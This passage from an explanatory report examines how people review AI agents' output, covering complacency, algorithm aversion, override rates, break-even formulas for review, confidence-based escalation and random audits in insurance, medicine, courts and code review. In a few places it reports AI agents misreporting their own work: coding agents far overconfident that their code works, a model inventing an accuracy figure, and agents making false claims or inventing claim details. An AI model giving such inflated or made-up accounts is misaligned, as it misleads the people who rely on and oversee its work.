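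Seeing the agent fail may have made people more attentive only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50 percent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 percent), but those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants fixed 39 percent of silent defects before a visible failure and 40 percent after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the fading effect suggestive rather than conclusive. It would fit the flight simulator result, where steady performance made people less watchful, but it needs a larger study.

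The agent was wrong in two thirds of these tasks, far more often than an employer would tolerate. The experiment therefore shows how people miss common errors, which is a different problem from staying alert for one error in 200 tasks. Participants might also have tried harder on work that mattered to them, as one said the tasks "felt low stakes".

### Better AI and less effort

If reviewers grow more complacent as an AI succeeds, a better AI could make them worse at reviewing. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who read applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Each application described a real person who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare every decision with a test score. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a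 bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with AI recommendations that were right about 75 percent, 85 percent or all of the time. Those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Everyone judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 without feedback. The results below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjust for differences between the groups.

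| Accuracy of the AI | Followed its advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI followed it more often and spent much less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI. Dell'Acqua describes the recruiters with the better AI as falling asleep at the wheel. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI may instead have made people work harder. The study's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly.

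The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The difference between 75.4 and 74.4 percent could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a 10-point scale that gave more credit for being confidently right and less for being confidently wrong. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker AI averaged about 7.4 and those with the better one about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

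Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters who used the better AI relied on it too little. The AI was right 85 percent of the time by itself, while the recruiters were right 74 percent of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, so its stated accuracy may not explain the difference. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would hold up in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

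The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people examine a recommendation less when they believe it comes from a better system. It is weak support for choosing a worse system, because extra effort helps only when reviewers can improve on the AI's recommendations, and most of the gain with the weaker AI came from the more experienced recruiters.

### When light checking is rational

A reviewer who checks lightly may be making a sensible choice if the agent is nearly always right and checking takes time. Dzindolet and colleagues describe misuse as relying on an aid when a rational decision maker would do better to ignore it, so a reviewer who accepts a rare wrong answer from an excellent agent may be unlucky rather than misusing the agent.

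Dell'Acqua's mathematical model makes a similar point. A worker can either follow the AI at no cost or pay a cost, *C*, to find out the right answer for certain. *C* is a fraction of the value of one correct decision. After seeing the AI's recommendation, the worker thinks there is a probability *P* that the candidate is good, and checks only if the answer is uncertain enough:

*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

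Suppose there are 100 candidates and the effort of checking each one offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision (*C* = 0.1). If the AI's advice leaves a 15 percent chance of error on each candidate, the worker checks them all and makes 100 correct decisions, but the effort offsets the value of 10, leaving 90. If a better AI leaves a 5 percent chance of error, the worker checks nobody and makes 95 correct decisions. The worker is better off with the better AI, even though accuracy falls from 100 to 95 percent. The weak point is the assumption that checking always reveals the truth, since the recruiters who worked without AI were right only 72 percent of the time.

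Apparent complacency may also be a reasonable use of attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how operators in a flight simulation should divide their attention when one of their tasks is automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applying the model to data from earlier research showed that people with highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. A missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, because even the best strategy involves looking away some of the time.

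For a reviewer, a check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent is wrong on 2 percent of insurance claims, a check finds 60 percent of its errors, and each check costs $5 of an adjuster's time. If a typical error costs $250, a check saves $3 on average, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth making. If a typical error costs $20,000, a check saves $240. A full calculation would also subtract the harm done when reviewers overturn correct answers. Light checking makes sense for the small claims, provided the insurer knows the agent's error rate and would notice if it rose.

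Reviewers often don't know the error rate, since they learn only about the errors they catch. Checking also takes their own time, while the mistakes they miss usually hurt someone else. Anthropic's testers lost nothing by approving a dangerous command, so approving without checking carefully may have been rational for them. A medical director at Cigna saved time by signing quickly, and the patient got the bill. Light checking can be rational for the reviewer even when it is bad for the employer or the customer.

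The argument also fails when an error is rare but very expensive and the check is cheap. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy work worth $50,000, an average loss of $5 per command. Reading a command for ten seconds costs a developer who earns $100 an hour about 28 cents. Even if she caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, each reading would save 68 cents on average, so by this arithmetic she should read every command. But she would have to stay attentive through about 10,000 commands to see one dangerous one, and the testers' catch rate had fallen to about 5 percent after 50.

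## Why people reject or ignore correct output

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject or ignore correct answers. This disuse takes three forms. An adjuster may never open the agent's summary, may read it and overrule it, or may set it aside, work through the whole claim herself and reach the same answer.

The override rate shows an employer only how often people overrule the agent. An adjuster who never opens the agent's summary shows up only in a usage log, if at all. One who redoes every claim by hand looks like an ideal user because her decisions nearly always match the agent's, but she saves no time. If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to review, redoing 20 claims a week instead of reviewing them takes more than eight extra hours.

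People have little reason to ask an AI agent for an answer when checking it takes as long as producing it themselves. The university security analysts hardly used their agent while they had to repeat each of its searches to trust the result.

### Mistakes that people see

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In their experiments, people made forecasts such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, by a person (sometimes themselves), by both, or by neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would decide their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person.

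People who watched the model forecast students' results saw it make mistakes, since nobody can forecast those results exactly. They then lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who had made the same error.

Rejecting an agent because it made some mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 3 claims in 100 wrong, and an adjuster working alone gets 8 wrong. If she finds the agent's three mistakes and goes back to deciding claims by herself, she will make more than twice as many. She may never hear about her own eight, because nobody checks her work as closely as she checked the agent's.

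An AI's mistakes can also look foolish, which makes them hard to forget. In the image-labelling experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) warned participants that the AI might do well on images they found difficult and still miss some that looked easy. He included the warning because earlier research had found that people may overreact to a single bad recommendation.

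### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

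If someone guesses 150 pounds, receives advice of 170 and settles on 160, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from people.

The two groups of researchers had asked different questions. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose once between a model and a person, often just after they had seen the model make mistakes. Participants in the other experiments had not seen the algorithm fail, and they could move their answers part of the way towards its advice. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's. Dzindolet's students faced the same choice, and most backed their own answers over those of a better computer aid. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice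 less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

An experienced reviewer therefore has several reasons to lean towards disuse, because she knows the work, can fall back on her own judgement, and has probably seen the agent fail. But this depends on her noticing the failures. People who miss an agent's mistakes tend to become complacent, so the same agent could lead to disuse in one reviewer and over-reliance in another.

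### False alarms

A system that keeps raising false alarms repeats the same visible mistake, and hospitals have had this problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn about an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous combination. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of such alerts.

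Those percentages do not reveal how many of the alerts deserved attention. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, went further and judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians had overridden 52.6 percent of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers considered about 53 percent of the overrides appropriate. Two kinds of alert show how little an override rate means by itself:

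| Alert | Clinicians overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | about 6 in 100 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | about 69 in 100 |

Clinicians overrode the allergy alerts and the kidney alerts at almost the same rate, even though most of the allergy alerts they overrode were false alarms and most of the kidney alerts they overrode were good advice. They may have learned to dismiss useful alerts from seeing useless ones, though the figures cannot prove it. These alerts came from fairly simple rules, and an AI agent could take more of a patient's history into account. But people will probably ignore an agent that flags too much, just as Elastic's analysts stopped reading summaries that were often wrong.

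### Confidence in one's own judgement

People may also overrule a system because they overestimate how much they know. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by asking professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

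The researchers found that radiologists made two errors compared with someone who combined all the evidence correctly. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image makes both a radiologist and the AI suspect pneumonia, the AI's agreement should add only a little to her confidence, because the same shadow may have misled both. So a radiologist can rely on an AI too little when it disagrees with her and too much when it agrees. Almog attributes the disappointing results mainly to overconfidence and this neglect of shared evidence.

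Many American judges receive a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and they are free to ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Most judges' choices about which recommendations to override were no better than random.

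It is hard to tell from court records whether judges are right to override the algorithm. Researchers can see what a defendant does after a judge releases him against the algorithm's advice, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and how those defendants behave gives a clue to what the detained defendants would have done.

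The more successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm did not have. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is weak evidence of how a defendant will behave. This explanation is tentative because the study included only 62 judges, about six of them in the successful group.

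Overconfidence would explain most of these overrides, since judges who knew how badly their overrides turned out would presumably make fewer. But a high override rate can also mean that the algorithm is poor, so it does not necessarily show that judges are averse to algorithms. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and receiving them did not significantly change how often the judges were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that one team analysing such decisions also found that the risk score was less accurate than judges working without it and recommended cash bail too often.

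Judges sometimes have goals that an algorithm's recommendation does not reflect. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges departed from sentencing recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marriage and job were all associated with more lenient sentences than recommended, while Black defendants tended to receive longer ones. Better predictions cannot settle whether a judge should be lenient towards someone with a steady job. The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend and may reflect bias. An earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's study reported that judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce.

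Not every court shows this pattern. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 percent. Almog reads this as a sign that a recommendation can protect a judge's reputation if a defendant she releases later commits a crime.

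### Being seen to rely on AI

Concern for their reputation can also lead people to reject AI output. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on the job site Upwork to label images. Each worker chose a label, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. An HR specialist then rated the workers, and the top 30 percent could come back for twice the pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

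Workers switched their answers in 30.5 percent of cases when their use of AI was private and in 26.2 percent when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent when their use was visible. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at picking which recommendations to follow.

The instructions made clear that specialists should rate people only on how accurate they were likely to be next time, but workers still worried that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. Almog let them choose a quality for him to praise in their public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal their use of AI. They had some reason to worry, because workers who later rated one another marked colleagues down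 for using AI, even though the raters' own pay depended on picking accurate people. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a colleague's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

In an earlier online experiment by Almog, 220 participants earned a bonus based only on accuracy, and the AI was right 85 percent of the time. Half of them learned that a researcher would mention their use of AI in a one- or two-minute video call. This lowered the share of images on which they switched to the AI's answer from 44 to 39.5 percent, and their accuracy from 80.9 to 78.2 percent. For every ten extra recommendations they rejected, they lost about six correct answers.

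The effects were modest, and labelling blurred images is very different from deciding an insurance claim. But the results suggest that a common form of supervision could backfire. If an insurer displays override rates to catch people who approve everything, its adjusters may start overruling good recommendations to show that they are thinking.

### Losing control

Bainbridge's night operators switched their plant to manual control after the managers had gone home, perhaps because they wanted to run it themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested how much control people need before they will use a model's forecasts. Participants predicting students' scores on a standardised test chose between their own forecasts and a model's. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, and about three quarters chose it when they could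 adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points.

In a further experiment, letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 points worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to 10. People seemed to want some say in the result but didn't need much. They also made better forecasts, because a good model's forecasts with small human adjustments were more accurate than the ones people would have made without it.

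A reviewer who can reject any result has far more control over it than one who can only edit it slightly, but she may have much less control over her job. Her employer decides whether she uses the agent, which cases it handles and how quickly she has to respond. Geoffrey Conrad, the claims executive in Alabama, told Taylor that people in his profession were exhausted by the amount of AI "being shoved down our throats". Letting him edit an agent's recommendation by a few dollars would probably not change his mind.

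### Developers and agents' comments

Software projects keep unusually detailed records of what people do with AI's advice. When an agent reviews a pull request, the developer decides what to do about each comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 public Python projects.

Someone had marked 71 percent of the comments as resolved. The rate was 72.9 percent for Copilot, 67.2 percent for Cursor and 54.8 percent for Codex. That left 15,652 unresolved comments, and only 1,056 of them, about 7 percent, had received a reply. It would be easy to conclude that developers had ignored the rest. The researchers read 470 of the discussions to find out why the comments were still open:

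| Why the comment was still open | Discussions |
|---|---|
| The developer had accepted it but not marked it as resolved | 114 |
| The developer had written the code that way on purpose | 112 |
| The comment was wrong | 67 |
| The developer disagreed with it or questioned it | 39 |
| It needed more discussion | 36 |
| The developer passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| The developer put it off | 25 |
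| The developer accepted the flaw as a reasonable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already contained the fix | 12 |
| The developer dismissed it as worthless | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

Almost a quarter of these comments had in fact succeeded. In another 79 cases, the agent had made a false claim or overlooked an existing fix, so the developer was right to reject the comment. Disuse is most likely among the 50 comments that developers disputed or dismissed, but some of those must also have been bad. The researchers sorted the discussions by what developers said and did not test whether the developers were right, so a developer who replied "I don't think there's a bug here" may have been wrong.

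In 29 percent of discussions, a project's most active contributors turned down a comment because the code was intentional, compared with 17 percent for other developers. These experienced developers may know more about why the code looks as it does, and may also be quicker to defend it, as the professional forecasters were with their own estimates.

Convenience also matters. Developers resolved 75.5 percent of the comments that came with a ready-made code change and 64.6 percent of those that didn't. Agents may find it easier to write fixes for simple problems, which would explain part of the difference. A resolved comment also doesn't always mean that the developer followed the advice, since anyone on the project can close a discussion without changing the code. Most unresolved comments got no reply, and these are even harder to interpret, because some developers probably fixed the problem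 without saying so and others probably never read the comment.

### What adjusters' complaints show

Claims adjusters appear to dislike AI more than any other workers do. Claims Journal reported that 98 percent of adjusters' comments about AI in Glassdoor employer reviews between June 2025 and May 2026 were negative, compared with 53 percent across all jobs. The figure was 81 percent for writers, editors and journalists and 80 percent for accountants, according to *Employees Absolutely Loath AI in the Workplace, Survey Finds* (Wilkins, 2026).

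The 98 percent is a share of the comments that mention AI, not of adjusters. If 50 out of 1,000 reviews mentioned AI and 49 of those complained about it, the figure would be 98 percent, even though the other 951 reviewers made no complaint about AI. People choose whether to write a review and whether to mention AI, and those with a grievance have more reason to do both.

Glassdoor's method of counting is crude too. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) explains that Glassdoor searched for keywords and counted a comment as critical if it appeared under "cons". An adjuster who listed her employer's lack of AI tools as a drawback would presumably count as a critic of AI. The AIDE Institute, a research group, analysed reviews of large American companies over a longer period and found much less hostility. Its highest negative figure was 27.5 percent, at companies whose leaders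 talked about AI more than they put it into practice.

The adjusters are probably angry partly because they fear for their jobs, since many adjusting jobs have disappeared. Across all occupations, 20 percent of critical comments were about AI replacing people and 14 percent were about being forced to use it, according to HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. A quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs.

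Someone who expects an agent to replace her has little reason to help it succeed, but fear could just as well make her do whatever her employer asks, including using the agent all day. Gallup finds that using AI more often does not seem to ease workers' fear of losing their jobs to it, so many frightened people are evidently using it. The 98 percent doesn't measure disuse, because no Glassdoor review records whether its author accepted or rejected an agent's answers.

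Many of the complaints are about the quality of the work, like Ahmad Jackson's about misrouted claims and invented details, and rejecting output with such errors is part of an adjuster's job. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who now advises insurers, told Taylor that a smudge on a lawyer's document can lead an AI to make something up, and the insurer then pays the wrong amount. A point missing from a medical summary can also lead to a wrong payment. Customers usually don't know that AI was involved and blame the adjuster.

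Telling a justified refusal from disuse requires checking whether the rejected output was right. Suppose an adjuster overrules an agent on ten payouts, and a colleague later checks all ten against the original documents. In seven, the agent had misread a figure, so the adjuster was right to step in. The other three are disuse, because the agent's amount was correct and she replaced it with a wrong one. She would very likely have the same opinion of AI if three of the refusals had been justified and seven had been disuse.

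Redoing an agent's work can make sense even when the agent is usually right, because finding its mistakes may take as long as doing the work. Suppose software sends 85 of 100 new claims to the correct department. An adjuster who ignores its choices and sorts all 100 herself has disregarded 85 correct answers. She is wasting her time if she can spot the 15 mistakes at a glance. But if she has to read every claim to find them, the software has saved her no time, and she may as well sort them herself.

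Jackson told Taylor that AI helps with administrative tasks, and he still uses it for what he calls "nuisance calls", such as extending someone's car rental by a few days. Mistakes on these calls are easy to spot and fix.

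## Which decisions a person should review, and how

An employer can work out whether a review is worthwhile if it knows how often the agent is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. The rule for light checking compared the errors a check prevents with the time it takes. A full calculation also counts the correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones.

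### When a review pays

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, whoever caused it, and *c* is the cost of the review. A review can change the outcome in two ways:

- The agent is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. The chance of this is *p* × *h*, and it saves *L*.
- The agent is right and the reviewer overturns it. The chance of this is (1 − *p*) × *f*, and it costs *L*.

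The review is worth making if the average saving, minus the average damage, is more than the review costs:

*p* × *h* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a reviewer catches 20 percent of an agent's errors and wrongly overturns 10 percent of its correct answers. The agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, and each error costs $500, whether the agent or the reviewer makes it. The reviewer's corrections save an average of $5 per case, but the wrong overrides cost $47.50. Review therefore loses $42.50 per case, not counting the reviewer's pay.

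Her colleague Ben catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of correct answers. He reviews harder cases, on which the agent is wrong 40 percent of the time. On average, his corrections save $140 per case and his wrong overrides cost $15, so each review gains $125 minus the cost of his time.

If reviewing were free, it would break even at an error rate of

*p* = *f* ÷ (*h* + *f*)

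This is 33 percent for Ana and about 7 percent for Ben. Even Ben would lose $6.25 on each of Ana's cases if he took them over. A more accurate agent is harder to improve on. If an agent is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of its errors does more harm than good if she wrongly overturns more than about 7 of every 1,000 correct answers.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule for agents that can ask a person for help. An agent should escalate a case when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). If a review costs $10 and an error costs $500, the agent should escalate any case it is less than 98 percent likely to get right. This is the review formula with a perfect reviewer, because the paper's model defines the right answer as whatever the person would prefer. With the same costs, Ben should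 see only cases the agent is less than about 91 percent likely to get right, and Ana only those it is less than 60 percent likely to get right. An employer that used the 98 percent threshold would send Ana many cases she would make worse.

### When one mistake costs more than another

The formula so far treats all errors as equally bad. If they aren't, it needs one loss for the agent's errors and another for the reviewer's:

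*p* × *h* × (loss from the agent's error) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × (loss from a false override) > *c*

Suppose a wrongful denial costs $5,000, counting the customer's hardship, and an overpayment costs $500. Ana reviews an agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time:

| The agent recommends | If the agent is wrong | If Ana wrongly overturns it | Ana's effect per case | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
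| Denying the claim | Wrongful denial, $5,000 | Overpayment, $500 | Gains $2.50 | 5% |
| Paying the claim | Overpayment, $500 | Wrongful denial, $5,000 | Loses $470 | 83% |

Having Ana review denials is barely worthwhile, and only if her time costs almost nothing, while having her review payments is very harmful. This supports concentrating skilled reviewers on denials, as Allianz does when it sends Nemo's potential rejections to experienced handlers. An insurer can also limit the harm on payments by having a colleague take a second look when Ana doubts one, instead of letting her override it. Her mistaken doubts would then take up some time instead of causing wrongful denials.

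Which decisions the formula selects for review depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If the insurer left out the customer's hardship, a wrongful denial might look like a saving, and the formula would favour reviewing payments rather than denials.

### How often people improve on an AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by how much performance varies within the groups. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

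The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. Its AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate and the combination was 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate and the combination was 90 percent.

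Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. A simpler reason, which follows from the formula, is that a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for a person to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. In over 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this was close to a review.

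Most of those systems were older than generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown whether a reviewer made the AI's results worse. A manager who compares reviewed output with the old manual process can't tell either.

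*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a result that matches the break-even rule. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they both agree on. Then the combination outperforms the AI alone only if the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the person's answer is used instead of the AI's.

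They also published counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The formula can be applied to those counts:

| Task | AI wrong | AI's errors corrected | AI's correct answers overturned | Break-even error rate | Accuracy compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% | −5.6 points |
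| Heart traces | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% | −3.6 points |
| Knee scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | −3.0 points |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | −0.5 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% | +4.3 points |
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% | +7.3 points |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% | +10.4 points |

The formula necessarily predicts who gained and who lost, because gains and losses are calculated with the same arithmetic. The useful finding is that trained clinicians gained accuracy in some tasks and lost it in others. In the four tasks where accuracy fell, the AI alone had been more accurate than the clinicians alone, and in the other three the clinicians had been slightly more accurate.

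Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee scans suggest a different explanation, because the radiologists' main problem was disuse. They corrected two thirds of the AI's errors, a far better rate than Ana's, but still lowered its accuracy by overturning a fifth of its correct answers. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, which may have affected how much the clinicians trusted it.

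### Help that works when the AI is right

People could also improve on an AI's results by handling only the cases where they are likely to do better than it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, and a majority vote of ordinary people recruited online was right 49.9 percent.

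People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so sending questions to people could raise accuracy by at most 8.9 points. The best method, which used how confident the AI and the people were, raised it by 0.4 points. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

The researchers then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. The help mostly made people better at adopting correct answers, but a reviewer's job is to catch wrong ones. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

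In another arrangement, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions about long texts but did not help detect deception. For example, the AI divided a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody asked whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. With this method, people's gains did not depend on whether the AI had been right. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the AI's answers, but elsewhere they describe participants as seeing them, so the explanation is uncertain.

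The participants were not experts, and they worked with one fairly small model. An adjuster reviewing claims might add more than a member of the public answering graduate-level science questions.

### Choosing cases by the agent's confidence

An agent could send people only the cases where its confidence is low. This saves a great deal of reviewing, but it depends on the agent's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong.

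Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks. Other agents built on the same model then inspected the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked. The inspecting agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73 percent success rate, but the actual rate was 35 percent. Models from Google and Anthropic were overconfident too.

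An agent's confidence score can be useful even if it is too high, as long as it is higher for good work than for bad. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' confidence useful for ranking cases, though too high to read as a probability. In the coding tasks, the ranking was also poor. Given one piece of code that worked and one that didn't, the GPT agents would have scored the working one higher about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

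An employer can correct for overconfidence by comparing scores with results. Suppose an insurer finds that its agent was right on only 80 percent of the claims it scored as 95 percent certain. For those claims *p* is 20 percent, well above Ben's break-even rate, so he should review them. The insurer must repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.

Models also differ in how readily they escalate decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. Some models tended to act once accuracy was a little over 50 percent, while others still tended to escalate above 90 percent. When they told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, and had it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 percent. After training, another model chose correctly every time, but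 this dropped to about 84 percent without the accuracy figure, because the model made one up. Teaching a model the arithmetic is therefore easier than getting a reliable estimate of how accurate a prediction is.

Sending people the hardest cases also changes the reviewer's side of the formula. In the complementarity study, people working alone did much worse on the questions that were difficult for the AI than on the full set. An insurer that measured Ben's catch rate on ordinary claims would probably overestimate his rate on the claims the agent can't settle.

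### Random audits

If people review only the cases where an agent reports low confidence, they will miss those where it is confident and wrong. An employer can look for these errors by having someone redo a random sample of unreviewed cases from the original documents. If the reviewer finds 6 errors in 300 claims, the agent's error rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent. If the reviewer finds none, the rate is probably below 1 percent.

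A random audit corrects few errors directly, since it covers few cases. It is mainly useful for estimating *p*, which the employer needs for every other choice. At $20 a claim, the audit of 300 would cost $6,000, which is hard to justify for a few hundred food claims but cheap for an agent that settles 100,000. The auditor must also be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If Ana audited an agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time, she would report an error rate of about 10.5 percent, and most of the "errors" she reported would be correct answers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend re-examining past decisions but give no figure for how much this helps.

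### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers cannot simply adopt the agent's answer if they record their own before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, and to keep a record of what the reviewer thought. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports also combining independent judgements from people and AI, which it reports is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

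In all seven studies, the clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. When a radiologist had read a knee scan correctly and the AI then gave the wrong answer, the radiologist's final answer was still right 91 percent of the time. But when the radiologist had been wrong and the AI was right, the final answer stayed wrong in 238 of 284 cases (84 percent). People can anchor on their own answer as well as on a machine's. The endoscopists who looked for colorectal lesions corrected their wrong answers much more often, in 77 percent of such cases. None of these studies had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order mattered.

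A reviewer who judges a claim before seeing the agent's recommendation also loses most of the time the agent saves, because she has to work out the whole claim herself. That may be reasonable for a disputed injury claim. For smaller claims, she could decide just one point, such as whether the policy covers the loss, and write it down before opening the recommendation.

### Prompts and explanations

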